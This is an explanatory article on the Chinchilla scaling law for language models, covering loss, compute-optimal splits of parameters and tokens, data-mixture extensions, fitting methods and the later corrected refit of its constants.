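# Chinchilla scaling laws and their extension to data mixtures and multiple languages

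## Loss, model size, tokens and data mixtures

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's performance from the resources used to train it. The best-known one for language models is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is named after Chinchilla, a model the team then built to test their results. The law predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. It has no term for the kind of text, which also affects the model's performance a good deal. Researchers have since extended the law with terms for the make-up of the training data, including its languages.

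### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

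Training scores these probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. Natural logarithms give a loss in nats, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. An average of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.135 for the correct token. No model can reach an average of zero, because most sentences could reasonably continue in more than one way.

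The average also depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, so that each has a total loss of 500 nats. If one tokeniser cuts the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the first model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token and the second 2.0. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss per token, also depends on the tokeniser. Comparisons between languages have the same problem, since the same tokeniser may cut one language into more pieces than another.

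Users care more about a model's answers than its loss, but scaling laws predict loss mainly because it changes more regularly with scale. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats test loss as the most important single measurement of a machine learning system, and describes it as following a predictable power law in compute, data and model size within one family of architectures. Benchmark scores are less regular. Zhao (2026), in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a score with a threshold can jump while the underlying loss changes smoothly.

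### Parameters, tokens and compute

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training starts from random values and adjusts them slightly after each batch of data to lower the loss. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. An epoch is one full pass over the training data, so a developer who trains for four epochs on a 100-billion-token corpus has D = 400 billion, although only 100 billion of those tokens are distinct. Hoffmann and colleagues kept all their runs below one epoch, so their law describes training without repeated data.

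Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count it as follows. Passing one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and for D tokens

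C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations

This leaves out the part of the calculation that grows with context length. Kaplan and colleagues judged that part small enough to ignore for the models they studied.

The same amount of compute could train a model with 140 billion parameters on 0.7 trillion tokens, or one with 35 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens. An earlier law from Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models trained on less data. Given ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, who ran their small experiments differently, concluded that model size and tokens should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

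### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Scaling laws for loss usually put a falling power law on top of a constant:

L(x) = E + A / x^α

Here x could be parameters, tokens or compute, E is the level that the loss approaches but never goes below, and the exponent α sets how fast the second term shrinks. With an exponent of 0.35, each tenfold increase in x divides the second term by 10^0.35, or about 2.24, leaving 45% of it. The table shows this for a made-up case in which E is 1.7 nats and the second term starts at 1 nat.

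| Increase in x | Second term (nats) | Loss (nats) | Log10 of second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.000 | 2.700 | 0 |
| 10× | 0.447 | 2.147 | −0.35 |
| 100× | 0.200 | 1.900 | −0.70 |
| 1,000× | 0.089 | 1.789 | −1.05 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.55 nats and the third by only 0.11. The last column, though, falls by the same 0.35 each time. That is why a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Subtract the constant, take logarithms, and the formula becomes

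log(L − E) = log A − α log x

which is a line with slope −α. Without the subtraction the curve bends and flattens out towards E.

Researchers can't measure the constant E directly, so they estimate it in the same fit as the exponent, and Zhao warns that an error in one distorts the other. For the first two rows of the table, assuming that E is 1.9 instead of 1.7 would give an exponent of 0.51, and assuming that it is 1.5 would give 0.27. The simplest laws of Kaplan and colleagues have no such constant. Their exponent for model size, 0.076, applies to the entire loss (doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95), so it is not comparable with an exponent like 0.35 that applies only to the part of the loss above E. The Chinchilla law adds E to two terms, one that falls as N grows and one that falls as D grows.

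### Domains, mixture weights and targets

Zhao adds that a fitted law is useful as long as the architecture, optimiser, tokeniser, evaluation and data mixture stay comparable from run to run. Keeping the data mixture comparable is restrictive because the mixture is one of the things a developer chooses.

Training corpora usually combine several sources. The Pile, an open English corpus of 825 gigabytes, includes web pages, books, academic articles and film subtitles. Each source or kind of data is called a domain, and a language can also be a domain. The mixture weights, h, are the shares of training tokens that come from each domain. If the weights for web pages, code and books are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then in a run of one trillion tokens the model trains on 600 billion tokens of web text, 300 billion of code and 100 billion from books. The weights sum to one, so raising one weight requires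 lowering at least one other.

The target domain is the data on which the developer measures the loss. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, separate this carefully from the loss on the training mixture, which is the average of the domain losses weighted by h. The difference is easy to miss. Suppose the model above ends with losses of 2.5 nats on web pages, 1.0 on code and 3.0 on books. Its loss on its own mixture is

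0.6 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.10

Now swap the first two weights, so that code makes up 60% of the data, and suppose the losses become 2.6, 0.9 and 3.0. The loss on the new mixture is 1.62. Nearly all of this large drop comes from averaging over more code, which is easy to predict, and the second model is worse on web pages. A fair comparison of two mixtures requires the same test text, so mixture laws predict the loss on a target.

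The target does not have to appear in the training data. Shukor and colleagues fitted one of their laws to the loss on OpenHermes, a small high-quality dataset that was not among their training domains. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that loss on outside text can be predictable. They trained models only on WebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and tested them on books, Wikipedia and general web text. The gap between the loss on these texts and the loss on WebText2 stayed roughly constant as both fell. A developer with several targets can fit a law for each and look for the mixture weights that minimise the average loss.

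Shukor and colleagues also assume that the mixture weights stay fixed throughout training, but developers sometimes change them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of SmolLM3, which used 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages and varied the mix of web text, mathematics and code.

### One large run

A developer can usually afford to train a large model only once, and must choose N, D and the mixture weights h before that run, based only on much smaller runs. There are too many possible mixtures to test them all. In steps of ten percentage points, three domains allow 66 mixtures and seven allow 8,008, even with model size and training length fixed. A law that predicts the target loss from N, D and h would let the developer fit the formula to a modest number of small models, then use it to calculate the best combination.

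*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a law using only runs with 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, then uses it to choose the mixture for a model with 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, one run at the larger size takes about 25 times as much compute as one at the smaller size.

The amount of compute saved depends on the size of the final run. Shukor and colleagues used about 2.5 × 10^22 operations on the small language-model runs for their main experiment, roughly four times the compute of the single 7-billion-parameter run they used as a test. The same amount would be about 4% of Chinchilla's training compute. They also found that runs with 10 to 20 different mixtures were enough for a good fit, which would reduce the compute needed further.

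### Fitting a law and testing it

To fit a law, researchers train a set of models with different values of N, D and h and record the target loss of each. They then find the constants that bring the formula's predictions closest to those losses. Hoffmann et al. and Shukor et al. measure closeness with the Huber loss rather than the simplest measure, the sum of the squared gaps. The Huber loss squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of any one unusual run on the fit.

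A close match to the runs used in the fit is weak evidence for a scaling law, because a formula with enough adjustable constants can match almost any data. The Chinchilla law has five constants. The largest law in Shukor and colleagues' main fitting procedure has 37, for eight domains. Researchers therefore usually leave some runs out of the fit and compare the law's predictions with the losses of those runs.

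The choice of held-out runs matters a lot. Predicting the loss of a new mixture at a model size and token count within the range of the fitted runs is interpolation. A developer with one large run needs extrapolation, which means predicting the loss of models that are larger, or train for longer, than any in the fit. Shukor and colleagues fitted their language-model laws on models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters with at most 46 billion tokens, then tested them on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with up to 150 billion tokens. Extrapolation can fail even after a very good fit, and Zhao's examples of causes include running out of high-quality data and changing the length of text that the model processes at once. Zhao also recommends checking the pattern of the errors, because if the predictions are consistently too high or consistently too low as models grow, the formula is probably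 missing something.

### Measuring the error

Researchers report the quality of predictions in several ways, and the results can disagree sharply.

Mean relative error (MRE) is the gap between predicted and observed loss, divided by the observed loss and averaged over the runs. In the large-model test by Shukor and colleagues, the simpler of their two main laws had an MRE of 0.31% on C4, a corpus of filtered web text, and 4.45% on Wikipedia. A 1% error on a loss of 2.5 nats is 0.025 nats. For comparison, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing a run's random seed moved the loss by about 0.02.

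Rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order of the runs matches the observed order, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. The common version, Spearman's, is the correlation between the runs' ranks by predicted loss and their ranks by observed loss. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean they have little relation.

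R² compares the law with a very lazy competitor that guesses the mean observed loss for every run:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Perfect predictions give 1, and guessing the mean gives 0. Here are two invented laws, each predicting the loss of four held-out mixtures.

| | Observed | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.49 |
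| Mixture 2 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 2.48 |
| Mixture 3 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 2.47 |
| Mixture 4 | 2.55 | 2.65 | 2.46 |
| MRE | | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 |
| R² | | −2.2 | −0.44 |

A scaling law with a smaller MRE can still lead to a worse choice of mixture. Law B has the smaller MRE, but a developer who relied on it would pick mixture 4, the worst of the four. Law A's predictions are 0.1 nats too high for every mixture, but its lowest prediction is still for the best one.

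Both values of R² are negative, which means that the law's squared errors on the held-out runs add up to more than those from predicting the held-out mean for every run. R² cannot be negative on the runs used for a least-squares fit if the formula has a free constant, because the fit could always set that constant to the mean of those runs and set the other terms to zero. It can be negative on held-out runs, and their mean can only be known after seeing the results.

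## The Chinchilla loss law and the best split of compute

The Chinchilla law predicts the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from a fit to training runs. The form of the equation comes from a standard argument in statistics, which Hoffmann and colleagues adapted to language models.

### Three sources of loss

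The argument compares three predictors. The first is the best possible one, which gives every next token its true probability, given the tokens before it. The second is the best network that N parameters can form. The third is the network that a developer actually gets from a single pass over D tokens. Call their losses L1, L2 and L3. Then

L3 = L1 + (L2 − L1) + (L3 − L2)

This is always true, because L1 and L2 cancel. Each part corresponds to one term of the law:

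- L1 is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The law represents it by E.
- L2 − L1 is the cost of limited capacity. A network with N parameters can only approximate the true probabilities, and A / N^α is the loss this adds.
- L3 − L2 is the cost of limited training. The model has processed a finite sample of text and has made a finite number of adjustments. In a single pass these two limits go together, since more tokens also mean more adjustments, and B / D^β covers both.

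Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that both gaps shrink as power laws and that the training gap depends only on D. They based the second assumption on results in optimisation theory, where the speed of convergence does not depend on the number of parameters. A large network could in principle still need more tokens than a small one to get close to its own best loss.

Theory also suggests rough values for the exponents. For simple two-layer networks, the capacity gap should shrink like 1/N^0.5, and the training gap should shrink no faster than 1/D^0.5. The published fit has exponents of 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D, so in real models both gaps shrink more slowly than these rates.

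Because the terms are added, a surplus of one resource can only partly make up for a shortage of the other. With unlimited data, a model of fixed size would still have a loss of E + A / N^α.

### Three ways to find the best model size

The runs covered models from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and from 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. The main runs all used the same mixture of sources. From these runs, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways the best model size for a given amount of compute. Each way gives power laws in which the best model size N grows with compute C as C^a and the best number of tokens D grows as C^b. The exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to N times D.

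The first method uses whole training curves. The team trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths, and tracked how the loss fell as compute accumulated. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded the model size and token count of the run with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law to the results, which gave a = 0.50.

The second method holds compute fixed. At each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, the team trained models of many sizes and gave the smaller ones more tokens, so that every run at that budget used the same compute. Plotted against model size, the final losses form a U-shaped curve. Loss rises on the left because the models are too small and on the right because they were trained on too few tokens. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find its minimum, and a power law through the nine minima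 gave a = 0.49.

The third method fits the full formula to the final losses from both sets of runs and calculates the best split from the fitted constants. It gave a = 0.46.

| Method | a (for N) | b (for D) | Best model for Gopher's compute | Change in D/N when compute grows 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | none |
| Equal-compute runs | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 1.15 times higher |
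| Full formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 1.7 times higher |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | – | 24 times lower |

All three methods implied that Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time with 280 billion parameters, was far too big for its compute. The third method's lower figure was mostly a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced it to errors in the published constants, and their corrected fit has a = 0.51.

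Kaplan and colleagues found a much higher exponent partly because of how they handled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the final stage, when it is low, reduces the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, whatever the number of tokens. A loss taken from early in a long run is therefore higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point, which makes short training look worse than it is. With little compute, this makes a smaller model trained for longer seem best. The distortion disappears with a lot of compute, so the best model size seems to grow faster than it really does. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run and found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly raised the final loss.

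Most of the models in the earlier study were also much smaller, and many had fewer than 100 million parameters. To compare the two recommendations directly, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10^21 operations each. The model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, reached a lower loss than the model with 4.74 billion, close to the recommendation of Kaplan and colleagues.

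### Fitting the constants

The third method needs values for all five constants. To fit them, Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. A small difference between logarithms roughly equals the relative error, so a 1% error counts the same for a small model with a loss of 4 as for a large one with a loss of 2.

They applied the Huber loss to these differences with a threshold of 0.001, so it squares only misses below about 0.1% of the loss. A new random seed can easily change the loss by more than that, so most misses probably count only in proportion to their size. When they tried higher thresholds, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

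No direct formula gives the best constants, so the fitting program starts from a guess and changes the constants step by step until no small change improves the match. It can stop at a local minimum, where every nearby set of constants is worse but a distant one is better. The team therefore ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values each for α, β and the logarithm of E, and six each for the logarithms of A and B. They kept the best result. Its starting point was not at the edge of the grid, which suggests that the grid was wide enough.

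### Deriving the best split

With the constants known, the best split of compute follows from calculus. The developer wants the lowest L(N, D) for a fixed C = 6ND. Fixing C means that choosing N also determines D:

D = C / (6N)

Substituting this into the law leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A N^(−α) + B (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

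−αA N^(−α−1) + βB (6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and replacing 6N/C with 1/D gives

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Adding 1% to the parameters lowers the loss by about 1% of the left side of this condition, and adding 1% to the tokens lowers it by about 1% of the right side. Either change uses 1% more compute. If the left side were larger, the developer could lower the loss with the same compute by using more parameters and fewer tokens, or the reverse if the right side were larger.

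To solve for N, replace D with C/(6N) again and collect the powers of N:

N^(α+β) = (αA / βB) × (C/6)^β

Taking the root gives the best model size, and dividing C/6 by it gives the best number of tokens:

N_opt = G (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) (C/6)^b

where

a = β / (α+β), b = α / (α+β), G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponent for model size has β in its numerator because a large β makes the data term shrink quickly as tokens are added. A modest increase in tokens is then enough, so more of the extra compute can go into parameters.

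E does not appear in these formulas because it raises the loss of every model equally, and so does not affect which split is best.

### Why the ratio stays near 20

Dividing D_opt by N_opt gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D_opt / N_opt = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio is (B/A)^(1/α) at every scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A when α and β are both near 0.35. Raising B/A by 10% would then raise the ratio by about 31%, so the ratio is quite sensitive to the fitted values of A and B.

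The corrected fitted exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, are so close that a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters by only about 16%. The training-curve method of Hoffmann and colleagues also gives nearly the same ratio at different model sizes: 8 billion tokens for 400 million parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion for a trillion. The common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these results.

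### Gopher's compute as an example

DeepMind originally put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10^23 operations. The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues are

E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658

The exponents add up to 0.7136, so

a = 0.3658 / 0.7136 ≈ 0.5126

G = (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2085.43))^(1/0.7136) ≈ 0.1196

C/6 = 9.6 × 10^22

N_opt = 0.1196 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 7.2 × 10^10

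D_opt = 9.6 × 10^22 / (7.2 × 10^10) ≈ 1.33 × 10^12

The best model has about 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The law predicts the following for other ways of spending the same compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion | 5.3 trillion | 294 | 1.994 |
| 36 billion | 2.7 trillion | 74 | 1.979 |
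| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 1.974 |
| 144 billion | 0.66 trillion | 4.6 | 1.979 |
| 289 billion | 0.33 trillion | 1.1 | 1.994 |

For a fixed amount of compute, the loss changes very little near the best model size. A model half or twice that size has a loss only 0.005 nats higher, which is less than the effect of a new random seed, and about 18% more compute would make up the difference. A model a quarter or four times the best size would need almost twice as much compute to match the loss of the best size.

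### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had four times as many parameters but only 300 billion tokens. The corrected law, which did not exist yet, gives these losses for the two models:

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the text, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Limited capacity, A / N^α | 0.0815 | 0.0503 |
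| Limited training, B / D^β | 0.0752 | 0.1321 |
| Predicted loss (nats) | 1.9739 | 1.9996 |

Chinchilla's two reducible terms are almost equal. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers the predicted loss by 0.031 nats, but its shorter training raises it by 0.057, so Gopher's loss is 0.026 nats higher overall. This difference is large in terms of compute, since with the best split a developer could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute. It is small relative to the total loss because E makes up more than 90% of that total.

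Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher in testing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better on 51 subjects and worse on four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a larger, varied collection, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile. Because Chinchilla is smaller, it needs only about a quarter of the compute Gopher does to process each token.

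The comparison was a serious test of extrapolation, because Gopher's compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the equal-compute budgets, 3 × 10^21 operations. The test was not perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, a slightly different tokeniser, more precise storage of its parameters and slightly different proportions of data sources. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the changes to the optimiser and storage improved the loss on their own.

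These changes may help explain why Chinchilla did better than the law predicts. On the Pile's general web text, its loss was 3.5% lower than Gopher's, measured in bits per byte, which does not depend on the tokeniser. The law predicts a gap of 1.3% on the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that with four times as much training text, some of the test material is more likely to be in the training data, so they gave more weight to benchmarks such as MMLU.

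Gopher and Chinchilla used only roughly equal compute. The 6ND rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, while a fuller count by the team put Gopher at 6.3 × 10^23. This difference is too small to explain the result. Even for the lowest estimate of Gopher's compute, the law predicts a loss of 1.978 with the best split, below Gopher's 2.000.

The team had only these two comparable large runs and no tests at sizes in between. The experiment is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its training data, but it can't show that 20 tokens per parameter is better than, say, 15 or 30.

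### Training beyond the optimal ratio

The best split minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. It leaves out the compute needed to use the model afterwards, which can be much larger for a popular model. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, so if users process T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total is

total compute = 6ND + 2NT

A smaller N reduces both terms, but keeping the same loss requires a larger D. The next table compares three models for which the corrected law predicts a loss of 1.974 nats, and assumes that users process 10 trillion tokens. Compute is in units of 10^23 operations.

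| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 20.2 |
| 36 billion | 3.35 trillion | 93 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 14.5 |
| 18 billion | 23.7 trillion | 1,314 | 25.7 | 3.6 | 29.3 |

The 36-billion-parameter model takes 26% more compute to train than the optimal one but uses the least compute for training and use combined. Its savings in use make up for the extra training compute after about 2.1 trillion tokens, or a billion requests of 2,100 tokens each. An 18-billion-parameter model needs too much extra training to be worthwhile here. Below about 10.6 billion parameters, the capacity term alone is too large for any amount of data to bring the loss down to 1.974.

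Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, extended the Chinchilla law to include the compute needed to run the model after training. They reached a similar conclusion: developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the original law recommends. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, a law fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated how much the additional tokens help in very long training. The 18-billion-parameter model in the table would therefore probably need more than 23.7 trillion tokens.

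Another reason to choose a smaller model is repeated sampling, where a model produces several answers to the same question. A smaller model can produce more answers for the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when the compute budget includes this sampling, it is best to train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. The paper cites Google's Gemma-7B, trained on 6 trillion tokens, as an example. It puts this at about 857 times the recommended ratio, but 857 is the number of tokens per parameter, or about 43 times the recommended 20.

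Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that the number of training tokens per active parameter in models with downloadable weights has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or around 400 tokens per parameter. The examples below are from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* table, except the last, which is from the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026).

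| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.38 trillion | 2 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 438 |
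| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 2026 | 0.3 billion | 4.1 trillion | 13,700 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters varies a lot even within one model family. Meta trained every Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the largest stayed fairly close to the Chinchilla ratio, while the 8-billion-parameter model reached roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

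MNN-Pocket-0.3B is the extreme case because it has to run on users' own devices. Its developers chose its size after measuring speed and memory use there, so longer training was one of the few ways left to improve it. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the best use of the same training compute, about 7.4 × 10^21 operations, would be a model about 26 times larger, with 7.7 billion parameters, trained on only 160 billion tokens.

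The ratio is harder to define for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Beam, a model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 23.8 trillion training tokens, which is about 1,000 per active parameter but about 47 per total parameter. Compute per token depends mainly on the active parameters, but the inactive ones still add capacity, so neither ratio is directly comparable with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter.

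Reflection still used scaling laws to develop Beam. For each comparison of training methods or data, it trained a series of smaller models, all with the same number of tokens per active parameter. Fixing this ratio meant that compute determined both N and D, so the company could fit a simpler law with a constant and one power of C. Beam's final loss matched the law's prediction.

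## How reliable the fitted constants and the formula are

Besiroglu and colleagues found the errors in the published Chinchilla constants by reconstructing part of the original data from a figure in the paper and repeating the fit. Other researchers have since tested the parameter counts used in the fit and the formula itself.

### Repeating the fit

Each dot in the figure is a training run. Its position shows the model's size and training compute, and its colour shows the loss. The team read the coordinates and colours from the figure's file and matched each colour to the printed scale, which gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. Five of these had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute, so the team excluded them and fitted the law to the other 240.

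| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The standard errors come from bootstrapping. The team refitted the law 4,000 times, each time on 240 runs drawn at random from the original 240, with repeats allowed. The spread of the fitted values shows how much each constant depends on which runs are in the data. B is the least certain, with a standard error of 62% of its value.

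The original constants were wrong because of two mistakes. First, the fitting program minimised the average Huber loss over the runs instead of the sum. The same constants minimise both, but averaging over several hundred runs makes every improvement several hundred times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the minimum. Second, the printed paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and the more precise value appears only in comments in the paper's source files. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding makes the data term 13% too large.

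Both mistakes make the estimate of the best model size too low. The table compares the recommendations from different sets of constants for Gopher's compute, 5.76 × 10^23 operations. The last column shows the loss each choice would add, according to the refit to 240 runs.

| Constants | Best model | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 0.007 |
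| Original, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 0.003 |
| Refit to 240 runs | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 0 |
| Refit to all 245 runs | 123 billion | 0.78 trillion | 6 | 0.003 |

In the last row, putting the five unusual runs back raises B to 12,530 and β to 0.45, and lowers the recommended ratio from 18 to 6. (Besiroglu and colleagues report an exponent a of 0.51 for this fit, but its α and β give 0.57.) Leaving those runs out is reasonable, since no developer would train a large model on so little data, but five runs out of 245 shouldn't change the fit this much.

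The wrong constants would have done little harm at this scale, but the recommendation becomes less certain at scales further from the data. At 10^26 operations, the refit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, or models of 2 trillion down to 650 billion parameters.

The original paper greatly understated this uncertainty. It gave a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. In the refit, a has a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the original width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would require 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000 instead of 240. Hoffmann and colleagues had also bootstrapped their fit, but their program stopped early each time, when the constants had barely moved from their starting values. This made the results look much more consistent than they were.

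### Constants that compensate for each other

A and B are hard to estimate because a change in an exponent can almost cancel a change in its coefficient. For example, if β is 0.02 (one standard error) higher than in the refit, raising B by 66% keeps the data term the same at 100 billion tokens. The predicted loss then rises by 0.02 nats at 10 billion tokens and falls by 0.004 at a trillion, and training with a new random seed can change the loss by as much.

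More precise data would not fully solve this. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied noise-free artificial data generated from a law with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155. Near the correct constants, changing the exponents strongly affected the fit, but changing A or B hardly did. The fit was about 3.5 × 10^11 times as sensitive to changes in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one, so a fitting program can easily stop before A and B are right.

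They solve this by searching only over α and β. With these fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives their best values directly. This reduces the ratio of sensitivities to about 11. The team ran 9,216 fits with each method on noisy artificial data. The largest error in a was 34% with the new method, 44% with the original grid of starting points and 296% with a single random start.

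The equal-compute method of Hoffmann and colleagues avoids the five-constant fit, but it did worst in this comparison, with errors of up to 716%. The true loss curve at each compute budget is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is slightly off even with perfect data. Researchers also have to guess where the minimum will be, and may train too many models on one side of it. On published runs from Meta's Llama 3 project, the method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula did. Czech and colleagues estimate that using the method for the largest Llama 3 model would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million.

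### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had found a high exponent for model size, 0.73, because of their learning-rate schedule. Two teams tested this and found that the schedule has little effect on the best split of compute between model size and data. The way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters has a much larger effect.

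They left out the embedding parameters, a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. This table is a tiny part of a large model but can be most of a small one. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to the sizes of the models in the Chinchilla study:

N = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3)

N counts all of a model's parameters, and n counts all except the embedding parameters. A model with n = 1 million has N = 5.7 million, one with n = 10 million has N = 20 million, and one with n = 1 billion has N = 1.05 billion.

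Increasing n from 1 million to 10 million therefore multiplies the total size by only 3.5. If the number of tokens also grows 3.5 times, in line with the Chinchilla results, then compute calculated from n grows 35 times. The exponent therefore appears to be log 10 / log 35, or 0.65, instead of 0.50. Ignoring the embeddings also understates the compute of the smallest models, which raises the exponent further.

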